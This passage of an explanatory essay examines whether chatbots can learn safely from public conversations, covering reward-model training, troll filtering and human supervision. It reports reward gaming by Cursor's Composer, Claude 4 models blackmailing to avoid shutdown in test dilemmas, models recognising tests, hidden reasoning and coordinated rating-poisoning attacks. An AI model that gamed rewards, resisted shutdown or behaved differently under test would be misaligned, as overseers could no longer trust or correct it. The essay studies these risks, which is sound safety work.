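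Many requests get no follow-up. For each of these, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model that has the summary of the user's preferences picks the best as the preferred answer and the worst as the rejected one.

Jin and colleagues trained a model of eight billion weights on rewrites. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training, and 54.9% after training with the user's summary available. Ten people who compared answers directly preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 72.6% of cases.

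On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, nearly all of the improvement came without personalization. The untrained model scored 20.9%. Training with a reward model that had no information about the individual user raised this to 77.0%, and training with the personalized reward model raised it to 77.9%.

Training on rewrites improved the score on users' own requests by 23.4 points with the filters, but by only 2.5 without them. In LIGHT, by contrast, throwing out the worst episodes had made the model slightly less accurate. Filtering probably helped more with WildChat because some of its users give harmful feedback or contradict their own earlier requests, whereas most people in a game want to play.

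*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) does not use a reward model. Its method relies on a language model's ability to correct itself, in many cases, once someone complains. In the paper's example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The method gives this complaint to the same model and recalculates the probability of each word in its original answer.

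Let *x* be the conversation before the answer, *o* the user's next message, and *yᵢ* the *i*-th word of the answer. The learning signal for that word is

*Aᵢ* = log P(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*) − log P(*yᵢ* | *x*),

where both probabilities also take into account the earlier words of the answer. Suppose the model gave "water" a probability of 0.6 before it saw the complaint and 0.15 afterwards. Then *Aᵢ* = ln(0.15/0.6) ≈ −1.39, and training makes the word less likely in that position. "YES" keeps its high probability, so training leaves it more or less alone.

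The researchers applied this to 14,000 WildChat conversations. A model with eight billion weights improved by 0.8 to 2.6 points on all five measures, which covered instructions, writing, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 points on mathematics and coding. The gains are modest, but they required no ratings or paid annotators.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the hidden preferences of whichever user is talking. Developers usually want this, but it is a problem when the user wants to hear praise of Hitler.

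The method has some built-in protection, because it can only teach a model to respond as it already would after reading the user's message. If the model refuses to praise Hitler even when the user insists, it should learn little from the exchange. If it gives in, training makes it more likely to say the same thing to others without being pushed. Resisting manipulation in conversation would therefore help prevent the model from being corrupted by training. This is an inference from how the method works, and testing it would require hostile users.

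*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar technique to records from real shopping assistants and adds purchases as a signal. The assistant ranks products and receives a reward based on where it placed the one the customer bought: 1 for first place, 0.5 for third, and 0 outside the top ten. In a second stage, a language model sorts customers' follow-up messages by type, discards changes of topic and explains what seems to have gone wrong. A copy of the assistant that has read the complaint and the explanation then acts as the teacher. Both recommendations and replies improved on real shopping records without human labeling.

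Purchases are harder to fake than ratings, since a troll would have to spend money. They also have the advantage that customers make them for reasons other than grading a chatbot. Open conversation has no equivalent, because people don't buy anything after chatting about their weekend.

### What users know that models miss

A model that can correct itself after a complaint might also be able to find the mistake without one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and damaged each in four ways, for instance by reversing cause and effect. In one example, they removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. They then asked two models to improve the damaged answers, with and without feedback from a simulated user.

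Google's Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with it. A much smaller model went from 42.7% to 77.9%. In a test using 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, Gemini addressed the problem 70% of the time without the feedback and 89% with it, while the smaller model went from 26% to 53%.

The researchers then took the cases where only the version with feedback had fixed the problem and asked an AI judge which version was better. On the real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

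The figures from real conversations are less reliable than those from the damaged answers, where the researchers knew exactly what was wrong. In real conversations, they counted an answer as fixed if it did what the user's feedback called for, so accepting a false correction could have counted as a success. Human checks also agreed much less with the automatic verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.24 for real conversations and 0.81 for the damaged answers.

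Still, the result makes filtering look harder. Jin and colleagues got most of their improvement by using a reward model to discard bad feedback, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues show that an AI judge can also reject good corrections, particularly those the model could not have made on its own. Suppose one user truthfully tells the bot that the mayor resigned this morning, and another falsely says that the mayor once went to prison. A model whose knowledge stops last year cannot distinguish the true claim from the false one, so a filter will reject both or accept both, depending on how strict it is.

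### Products that learn within hours

Cursor's two coding models are still the clearest public examples of products that are frequently updated from live use. Composer's reward comes from users' responses and partly from the edits it makes.

Cursor updates its models often because its training method depends on fresh data. The method estimates which changes to a model's weights would have increased the reward, and the estimate is only right for output from the current model. After each update, the company has to release the new model and collect data on how users respond to it. Jain reports that the suggestion model came to make 21% fewer suggestions, while programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues measured a 2.28% improvement in how often edits stayed in the code.

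Composer also learned two ways to cheat. The engineers had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so it learned to issue such commands on tasks it would probably fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to catch with real users than in an artificial test, because people with work to do notice when a tool stops helping. This is plausible for programmers. But even though the weights updated automatically, the engineers had to monitor how often Composer edited code to discover that it was learning to ask unnecessary questions, and then rewrite the reward.

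Other developers can now build a similar loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system that trains on accepted and rejected code suggestions, then compares the new model with the old one before full release. This system also depends on a fairly clear signal, which a general chatbot does not get for most of its replies. That may be one reason the fastest public examples come from coding.

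### Why new training overwrites old skills

The main technical objection to online updating is catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer, researchers first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and there is some evidence that larger language models forget even more.

Training a network on new questions can spoil its old answers because it uses the same weights for many things. Imagine a network with just three weights, *u*, *v* and *w*, all equal to 1. It answers an old question with *u* + *v* and a new one with *v* + *w*, so both answers are 2. The old answer is right, but the new one should be 4. Training on the new question alone raises *v* and *w* equally until both are 2. This corrects the new answer but raises the old one to 3, because it also uses *v*. Nothing corrects this error, since the old question never comes up in training.

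The simplest remedy is replay, which means mixing old examples with the new ones. If the little network trains on both questions together, it can settle on *u* = 1/3, *v* = 5/3 and *w* = 7/3 and answer both correctly. The chatbots described above relied heavily on replay. Hancock and colleagues retrained on everything collected so far, and each round of LIGHT included all the earlier data. Meta mixed general text into BlenderBot 3's dialogue training, partly to preserve its language skills. Replay is reliable but takes more computation as the old material accumulates.

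Developers can also keep the new model close to the old one. The frozen copy in Jin and colleagues' formula helps, because training scores each change relative to what the old model would have done.

Another remedy is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. In the toy network, *u*, *v* and *w* would stay at 1, and an extra weight of 2 would apply only to the new question. A real adapter can affect old skills while it is switched on, but an operator can remove it to restore the original model. The most popular kind, LoRA, takes up about as much memory as a short phone video. It works well for small changes but poorly for large new skills.

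A separate memory store avoids the problem because it leaves the weights unchanged, but the bot gets better at conversation only if the stored notes contain useful lessons.

Google researchers have tried to combine these approaches. Their Titans design keeps the main model frozen and adds a small memory module that changes its weights whenever it receives surprising input. This could cause problems in public use, because trolls are good at producing such input. Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, has some layers that change immediately and slower ones that preserve older knowledge. A model built this way, HOPE, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion weights.

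Bing Liu, who in 2020 had proposed chatbots that learn on the job, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He also pointed out that people still have to prepare the training data, whereas a system that learned like a person would have to find its own lessons in its experience.

Results from real conversations are more encouraging, though they cover short periods. Kleine Buening and colleagues found little forgetting on their benchmarks after one round of training on 14,000 conversations. A bot that updated every five hours would go through about 1,750 rounds a year. If each round destroyed 0.1% of what remained of a skill and nothing restored it, about 17% of the skill (0.999¹⁷⁵⁰) would be left after a year. Tests before each release could miss a loss that small, so an operator would also need to compare the latest model with much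 older ones.

Safety training could wear away in the same way, but the evidence from conversational training is thin. Jin and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues report gains on benchmarks that measure capability and instruction-following, but a model could improve on these while becoming more willing to follow dangerous instructions. BlenderBot 3x became safer with further training, but its developers were training it to be safer. Continued learning can evidently make a model more or less safe, depending on what it rewards.

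### Nobody has tried this with an organized mob

BlenderBot 3 is the only open chatbot among these examples that both talked with many trolls and learned from the conversations. Xu and colleagues describe people who insulted it or tested its limits, but not an organized group with a common aim. Meta also had months to examine what users had written before training the model on any of it.

The WildChat studies are further from a real attack. The conversations had already taken place, mostly with a different model from the one being trained, so users could not say something false, see whether the model had learned it, and try again. Tay's attackers relied on that kind of feedback to find a command that worked.

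Jin and colleagues expect major gains from a model that continually updates on its own conversations, but they did not test this. They also predict that people will give more feedback once they know the model learns from it. This is probably true of users in general, including trolls.

A small group could have a large effect because honest feedback is scarce. In the three and a half months of BlenderBot 3 data that Xu and colleagues analyzed, users flagged only 2,272 of more than 2.7 million bot messages as inappropriate. A hundred people who each flagged 25 harmless replies as inappropriate would have added more such flags than all other users combined. Meta's crowdworkers could have spotted the false flags, but on the strict reading of the question, the bot would have to spot them without human help.

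## The case for learning under human supervision

Supporters of a third position want chatbots to learn from their users, but want people to choose the data, write the principles and approve each new version.

Gao, Peng and colleagues at Microsoft defended an early form of learning under human supervision in *Robust Conversational AI with Grounded Text Generation* (2020), when most commercial bots for booking and customer service still ran on hand-built rules. They wanted to rely mainly on a neural network, alongside some coded business rules and human teachers who would train the bot by talking with it. They thought a language model alone would never be enough, however large. In one of their examples, a bot replies "Okay" when a user asks it to choose between meeting at 2pm and 5pm.

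Larger models can answer that question, so size helped more than Gao and colleagues expected. Their practical argument has held up better. When a shop changes its refund policy, editing a rule is easier than collecting new conversations about refunds. And no model can check whether 2pm is free until somebody connects it to a calendar.

### From a complaint to a new version

Suppose a user asks about the mayor's political convictions and the chatbot invents a criminal record for her. The user types "No, I meant what she believes in" and clicks the thumbs-down button.

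The developer first needs permission to use the conversation. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced training on chats with Claude for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, but not for business, government or education customers. Anthropic presents this as the user's choice, but Engadget's *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* lists Claude with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among the products that train on consumers' chats unless the user opts out. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, objects to the defaults and told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Hey, You Should Probably Check Your Chatbot’s Privacy Settings*, that the wording of the opt-outs makes people feel they are harming the product by refusing.

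According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company can store the whole conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's identity, and may train on it. Anthropic may also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for the team that enforces its rules. A troll's conversation could therefore help improve troll detection without being used to teach Claude to converse.

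Policies on opting out of AI training differ, which affects whom a chatbot learns from. Meta gives Americans no way to opt out, while people in Britain and the EU can object through a form. Where opting out is possible, cautious people are probably more likely to do it, while a troll who hopes to corrupt the model has good reason to stay in. The effect may be small, since many people never change a default setting.

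Next, the developer filters the chats. Kantrowitz notes that many companies strip out identifying details. They can also discard spam and abuse. The conversation about the mayor is hard to filter because the bot falsely accuses a real person in it. A filter that removed every chat linking a politician to a crime would also discard the user's correction.

If the chat gets through, a person or another model judges the reply. Google has human reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats, and Meta paid crowdworkers to judge BlenderBot 3's messages. A reviewer might decide that the bot misunderstood the word "convictions", that it made up a fact, or both. This decision matters because a bot that learned only what the word meant would go on inventing criminal records for people whose names it understood. The reviewer or a model then writes a better answer, and the pair goes into the training data with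 many others.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes evaluating models after training with fixed tests for known failures, including violations of the Model Spec, the company's written principles for its models. OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. Even if nobody trained on the chat about the mayor, a tester could replay the question to see whether the new version still invents a record. In a third method, AI agents search for misbehavior by changing the task and trying again.

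These tests catch problems. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's report that those two models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and thezvi considers the problem partly fixed. But models increasingly recognize tests. OpenAI's researchers were surprised to find that models prone to reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests still helped to rank models, but a model's pass rate in a test is not a reliable estimate of its pass rate in public use.

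If the results are good enough, a person approves the release. The company keeps the old weights and can restore them, as OpenAI did in 2025 after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users. Users can't undo training on their chats in the same way. If they opt out with Claude, Anthropic stops using their chats for future training but keeps what it has already trained on, according to Engadget.

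The companies' documents cover permission and testing in some detail but don't explain how the companies choose among millions of chats, so outsiders can't tell how much Claude or ChatGPT learns from the public. Anthropic expects the chats to improve coding, analysis and reasoning. Its announcement doesn't include a comparison with a model trained without them, though the middle reading of the forecast needs one.

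### Principles instead of replies

Besides choosing data, the supervisor has to tell the model how to behave in conversations that nobody has collected yet.

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI for this purpose in 2022. *Anthropic da un giro en la privacidad*, an article from the Open University of Catalonia, describes it as governing Claude through ethical principles instead of human feedback alone. In the original method, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewrites. A model then compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these choices to train a reward model. People write the principles but don't script the replies. In the original work, they also rated how helpful the answers were.

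OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, are more specific. Developers break a policy into short statements about a reply, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it lectures the user". A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true, and the total reward is

*R* = *R*₀ + Σ *wᵢφᵢ*,

where *R*₀ is the ordinary reward for helpfulness and *wᵢ* is the weight of each statement. Suppose an apology has a weight of 1 and a lecture −2. A refusal that almost certainly apologizes (0.9) but may also lecture (0.5) gets 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1 from these terms. If a rewrite lowers the second probability to 0.1, it gets 0.7. The model learns to refuse politely and finds its own words.

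Anthropic has since tested which ways of teaching principles work best. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from a failure in fictional dilemmas, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Other companies' models also behaved badly. The researchers came to think that safety training had covered chat well but had left out situations where a model acts through tools such as email.

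The researchers ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, using tests that gave the model an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%.

Then they generated new examples with extra instructions that encouraged the model to reason about its values, and removed those instructions before training. The model still resisted temptation in every example, but now it explained why. The rate fell to about 3%.

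Conversations that looked nothing like the tests worked even better for their size. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and Claude drafts an answer, then rewrites it while consulting the relevant part of its constitution. About three million tokens, or pieces of words, of this advice reduced the rate to about 1%, compared with about 85 million tokens of the artificial temptations for the same result. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, so most of the benefit came from revising the answers to fit the written principles.

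The advice also helped on a broader audit. Training on near copies of the test mostly hid the problem, because it raised test scores without improving behavior on separate audits.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without this material, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is encouraging for a chatbot that keeps learning, but the rewards in that experiment favored harmless behavior, and thousands of users rewarding harmful behavior would be a harder test.

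Jack Lindsey's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* lists unwanted behavior by Claude and other AI systems, including hacking aimed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He also wrote that Anthropic needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape models' behavior.

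The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues tested only certain kinds of misbehavior and acknowledge that their tests could miss others. They also report that Anthropic's training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations had a narrow effect. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A chatbot might likewise learn not to accuse the mayor of crimes in an ordinary answer but still do so in a song. Each version therefore still needs testing, even when its principles are good.

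### Is a constitution a hand-written rule?

Someone who predicts a chatbot "without hand-written rules" might mean only that it has no scripted replies, or might also mean that it has no written principles or filters, which are weaker rules than scripts. Either reading is reasonable.

The argument for counting a constitution as hand-written rules is that people wrote it to control what the model says. In the advice experiment, the step that applied the constitution's text cut misbehavior from 19% to 1%. Developers also write constitutions because, like the sceptics, they don't trust the model to learn good conduct from the public.

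On the other hand, a constitution doesn't give replies word for word, as an AIML rule does. Nobody could predict Claude's next sentence from reading Anthropic's constitution. Kutasov and colleagues point out that the constitution does not directly mention the dilemmas in their tests, so the model had to work out how its principles applied. Similarly, a new receptionist who gets a staff handbook still has to learn how to talk to visitors.

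System prompts are harder to classify because they can contain almost anything. "Be careful with accusations" is a principle, but "If anyone asks about the mayor, say that you can't discuss her" is a scripted reply, even if a language model delivers it. Filters vary too. BlenderBot 3's keyword list worked much like an AIML pattern, with a change of subject as the response. A trained classifier learns its own patterns from examples, but people still decide what it should block.

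Constitutions, system prompts and filters also differ in what happens when someone removes them. A model trained on a constitution keeps what it learned, because the lessons are in its weights. Deleting a system prompt can change the model's behavior at once, as happened when GPT-4.5 played the Turing test without its written persona. Removing a filter lets the model's original replies reach the user. By this standard, training on a constitution is closest to education, while a filter is closest to a rule.

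If all of these count as rules, today's leading assistants fail the strict reading of the question, however they learn. For the answer to be yes, developers would have to build a public chatbot without ever telling it how to behave, and they have little reason to do that.

If only scripted replies count as hand-written rules, the strict reading becomes easier to meet, and most of the remaining difficulty lies in the learning. A chatbot could then check each proposed lesson against its constitution before updating. This might stop it from learning to praise Hitler, but it would not stop a polite lie about the mayor's prison term, because a constitution wouldn't contain facts about the mayor's life. The strict forecast would move from very unlikely to uncertain.

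The narrower meaning better fits the old dispute between scripts and learning, since Worswick and the Wilcoxes were defending writing replies by hand. But exempting a keyword filter would be generous. The choice doesn't affect the middle and loose readings, which already allow principles and filters.

### Objections to supervision

Critics can fairly object that people cannot review everything. A reviewer who checks one item a minute for eight hours gets through 480 a day. Cursor's suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day, so reviewing them all would take more than 800,000 people.

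Supervisors can check a sample instead, which usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fraction *q* of the training examples is poisoned and people inspect *n* of them at random, their chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With 300 poisoned examples in a million, that chance is 26% if they inspect 1,000 and 95% if they inspect 10,000. But a reviewer also has to recognize the bad example, and a planted rating in the coin-flip attack looks like one from an ordinary satisfied customer.

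Models can do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The improvements carried over to a test that the agents had not trained against and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

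This largely answers the objection about scale when a benchmark can measure the fault. Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because research on them is safer to automate. When people have to judge the results themselves, they may miss an automated researcher's mistakes. But a new kind of attack on a chatbot has no benchmark until somebody notices the attack.

Using models as supervisors also means trusting them, and a supervisor that shares the learner's blind spots will approve the learner's mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues used a preference model, which scores answers by how good people would find them, to choose training examples. The results were even worse than the 15% they got with a language model as judge. They suspect that the preference model, like Claude at the time, had a poor idea of how to behave in such dilemmas.

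Supervisors also benefit from seeing how a model reached its answer, but this is getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A reviewer who reads only the written reasoning could miss why a chatbot had started to favor some users' claims.

A supervising model can have an easier job than the chatbot. It can stay frozen while the chatbot learns, so users cannot corrupt it through their ratings, and people can check it on a few thousand difficult cases. An attacker would then have to fool both models. But a frozen supervisor's knowledge goes out of date, so it may reject true news, such as a mayor's resignation. Somebody has to update it, which again raises the question of whom to trust, though on a smaller scale.

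The need for supervision shows that an unprotected learner is unsafe, and sceptics may say this proves their point because the public still cannot teach a chatbot directly. But they also claimed that people had to write the replies, and approving a lesson, as Kuki's supervisor does, is different from writing a reply. BlenderBot 3x improved because the public supplied conversations that Meta's workers would not have thought of. The need for supervision therefore counts against the strict reading but not the middle one.

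### What approval costs

Even if a chatbot could learn safely without supervision, companies might never let one do it. A company gains by skipping approval only if

*c* > (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*,

where *c* is the cost of approving an update, including the delay, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of a serious failure without and with approval, and *L* is the cost of that failure. Say approval costs $100,000, a failure costs $50 million, and checking lowers the chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. These figures are invented, but with them approval saves $250,000 on average and is well worth paying for.

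Anthropic recently accepted a much longer delay for the sake of caution. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved over 100 more employees to safety projects, although no incident had prompted the decision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The decision concerned a powerful new model and the security of its weights, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbot updates. Still, a company that will wait six weeks for better safeguards is unlikely to object to spending a day checking what its chatbot has learned from strangers.

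The argument from incentives is weaker if learners become very robust. If the chance of failure were 0.1% without approval and 0.05% with it, checking would save only $25,000, less than it costs. But a company would need good evidence that the risk was so low, and the most convincing evidence would come from running the chatbot in public without approval. Few companies with a valuable reputation will volunteer to do that. A hobbyist might, but a bot with a few hundred visitors would not attract the attacks that companies worry about.

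Supervision could also fade gradually. Cursor already tests and releases new versions of Composer within hours. If the tests for a general chatbot became good enough, its supervisors might approve nearly every update without looking closely, and a manager could then remove the approval step to save money.

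## Whether a learner can tell honest users from hostile ones

Removing the approval step would be safe only if the chatbot could judge for itself which users to trust. Sceptics argued for scripts mostly on the premise that it can't. Supporters of live learning expect better software to solve the problem, while supporters of supervision want people to keep doing at least some of the judging.

### When a majority vote works

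The simplest method is to let users vote on each reply and have the bot learn whatever the majority says. Suppose five users rate a reply, and each independently has a 30% chance of being hostile. Honest users always vote correctly and hostile ones always vote wrongly, so the majority is wrong when at least three of the five are hostile. The chance of that is

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.163,

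or about 16%. With 25 raters it falls below 2%.

An organized group can outvote honest users because its members choose what to rate. Suppose 1,000 coordinated users all rate the bot's replies about one obscure phrase, such as an old nickname for the mayor, and only 200 honest users ever rate those replies. The group then makes up 83% of the raters. A majority vote of five raters drawn at random from that pool is wrong 96% of the time, and adding more raters increases the error rate. The total number of honest users doesn't matter, because almost none of them ever rate replies about the phrase.

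The system could choose the raters instead. Liu and Mazumder's buffer sends each new fact to randomly chosen users to confirm. If 1,000 of a million users are hostile, the chance that at least three of five random users are hostile is about one in 100 million.

But people don't have to answer. If hostile users answer every request and honest users answer one in a hundred, the hostile ones supply 9% of the answers. The chance of a hostile majority among five answers is then about one in 150, so a group that submitted the same lie 150 times could expect to succeed about once.

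### SafetyMix

Voting also leaves out each rater's past behavior. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a learner can use that history to find the trolls. Meta's researchers built the SafetyMix benchmark for this study.

The researchers started with 30,000 messages that paid workers had written, each with a correct label of "safe" or "unsafe". For half of the messages, the workers had tried to write something hard to classify, such as an insult without any rude words. In each run, the researchers divided 200 training messages among simulated users, about ten to each. Half of the users were helpers, who labeled everything correctly, and half were trolls, all of the same type. A small neural network then learned from all the labels to recognize unsafe messages, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled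 messages.

The researchers compared several filters. Per-example removal trains the classifier on part of the data, has it predict the labels of the rest, and discards every message where the prediction and the user's label disagree. Per-user removal makes the same predictions but discards everything from a user with too many disagreements. A combined filter discards all data from the worst users, then removes the messages with disagreements from the others. For comparison, the researchers also removed exactly the troll data, which they could identify because they had created the trolls themselves.

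| Type of troll | What the trolls do | No filter | Per-example removal | Combined filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpers only) | – | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Standard | Flip 80% of their labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master | Flip 80% of their labels, on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Safe | Call everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe | Call everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
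| Lazy | Label 80% of messages at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Gaslight | Submit only disguised unsafe messages and call them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The table gives the classifier's error rates. With standard trolls, the combined filter removed most of the damage. Even perfect removal left an error of 8%, compared with 4% for helpers only, because it left less training data. Per-user removal on its own had an error of 23%, worse than per-example removal, because it also discards the messages that trolls label correctly.

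A user's history helps a learner tell honest users from trolls. Suppose the classifier disagrees with 10% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's. A filter that discards each disputed message loses 10% of the honest labels and keeps 30% of the troll's. If each user has labeled ten messages, the filter can instead discard every user with five or more disputed labels. It then discards about 0.2% of honest users and keeps about 5% of trolls.

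But the same calculation also protects a patient attacker. An attacker who labels nine messages honestly and lies only about the mayor looks just like an honest user who made one mistake.

Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which gives each message *x* a trust score:

score(*x*) = α *f*(*x*) + (1 − α) *g*(*U*(*x*) \ *x*).

Here *f*(*x*) measures how well the user's label agrees with the classifier. If the classifier gives a message probability *p* of being unsafe, then *f*(*x*) is *p* when the user labeled it unsafe and 1 − *p* when the user labeled it safe. *U*(*x*) \ *x* is the set of the same user's other messages, and *g* is the average of *f* over them. The filter discards messages that score below a threshold.

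Suppose a user labels a message safe, but the classifier gives it a 60% chance of being unsafe, so *f* is 0.4. With α at 0.5, the message scores 0.65 if the user's other messages average 0.9, but 0.3 if they average 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the message if it came from the reliable user and discard it if it came from the unreliable one. This method reduced the error with standard trolls to 15%, and it was the only user-based filter that did no harm when everyone was honest.

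The paper is inconsistent about α. Ju and colleagues remark that setting α to 0 turns the method into per-example filtering, but in their equation α = 0 leaves out the message itself and counts only the user's other messages, so per-example filtering would need α = 1. The remark is correct for the version in the BlenderBot 3 report, where Shuster and colleagues describe the score as the message's own trustworthiness plus α times the sum for the user's other messages.

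### Trolls who praise bad behavior

No filter beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls, and most did worse. The trust score caught only 7% of their messages. Ju and colleagues suggest that part of the problem is that the training data contained no correctly labeled examples of difficult unsafe messages, such as disguised insults. The classifier could therefore learn from the trolls that such messages are safe, and then rate the trolls as trustworthy because their labels matched its predictions.

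*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praises a model for replies obtained by jailbreaking it. A learner that treated this praise as a sign of good replies would become easier to jailbreak.

The classifier in SafetyMix had only 128 million weights. A current language model would probably recognize many disguised insults without learning from users' labels, so the result is likely too pessimistic today for offensive language. It is still a fair warning about facts the model cannot know, such as this morning's news.

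The researchers also tested their filters on BlenderBot 3's public conversations. Paid workers judged 31% of 527 user messages to be poor, for example off topic, nonsensical or rude. Of these, 42% were rude or inappropriate, or about 13% of the sample. Someone who wrote one unsafe message was more likely than others to write another, so the trust score detected bad messages better than a filter that scored each message separately.

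This supports the main result with real people, but it tests how well a filter finds rude messages rather than dishonest ratings. None of the trolls in SafetyMix changed tactics after a filter caught them. Ju and colleagues studied a single round of learning and say they don't know whether errors would grow or shrink over many rounds.

### Letting users police each other

Another approach is to have honest users correct what the trolls have taught. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Chkroun and Azaria, 2018) describes Safebot, a chatbot that learned replies from instructions such as "If I say how old are you? say I am 24 years old". If a user objected to a reply, Safebot deleted it, saved it as a malicious example, and then refused to learn anything too similar.

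Four people tried Safebot. One taught it 15 ordinary replies, and another, playing a troll, taught it 52 replies, most of them offensive. A third came across some of the offensive ones and told the bot to watch its language, so it removed them. The fourth tried to teach it two more offensive replies, and it caught one. With so few people, the trial shows only that the mechanism can work.

Its weakness is that trolls can object too. Chkroun and Azaria expected that some users would call every reply offensive, which could make Safebot forget everything it had learned and later reject lessons from honest users. As a partial remedy, they marked a user as malicious only after at least three of that user's replies had drawn objections. A single troll could still get an honest user marked as malicious by objecting to three of that user's replies.

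### Why a consistent liar is useful

In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposed keeping the trolls' labels and correcting them. SafetyMix's filters rely on having enough honest users for the classifier to learn mostly correct labels, so a large and consistent group of trolls could overwhelm the filters. Ilagan borrowed a method from school essay grading, where several people mark each essay and a statistical model accounts for strict and lenient graders.

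In the experiments, the system assigned each of 200 messages to five of 50 simulated users. Latent class analysis then sorted the messages into two groups and estimated how each user tended to label each group. If nine users keep calling one group "safe" and a tenth keeps calling it "unsafe", the tenth user's labels still help show which messages belong together.

This is why consistent trolls were easier to correct for than random ones. Someone who always lies in answer to yes-or-no questions tells you as much as someone who always tells the truth, once you know which is which. Information theory makes this precise. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right with probability *p* carries

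1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. Ilagan's helpers were right 95% of the time, so each of their labels carried about 0.71 bits. A "diligent" troll who flipped 95% of labels was right 5% of the time, and the formula gives the same 0.71 bits. A "lazy" troll who labeled 95% of messages at random was right 52.5% of the time, which is worth about 0.002 bits.

Even when 90% of the users were trolls, the method recovered the correct labels accurately if the trolls flipped 95% of theirs. When the same number of trolls answered at random, it did badly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. In SafetyMix, random trolls had done less damage than consistent ones, because half of their labels were correct by chance. Random trolls are therefore harder to correct for, even though they do less harm to a system that accepts every label.

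The method still has to identify which group of messages is safe, because a crowd of liars produces the same pattern as a crowd of honest users, but in reverse. Ilagan assumed that the larger group was safe, reasoning that any decent chatbot says safe things more than half the time. That assumption is reasonable for offensive language, but no similar rule exists for deciding whether a claim about a politician is true.

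The method also detected only trolls who lied about nearly everything. If a troll labeled 19 messages honestly and one falsely, the method would class the troll as a helper and accept the false label. Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare the method directly with SafetyMix's filters, so it isn't clear which would do better against the same trolls.

### How few bad examples are enough

In these experiments, simulated users label messages for a small classifier. Newer methods for training large models on conversations are not automatically safer. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which learns from users' complaints, doesn't by itself distinguish honest signals from hostile ones.

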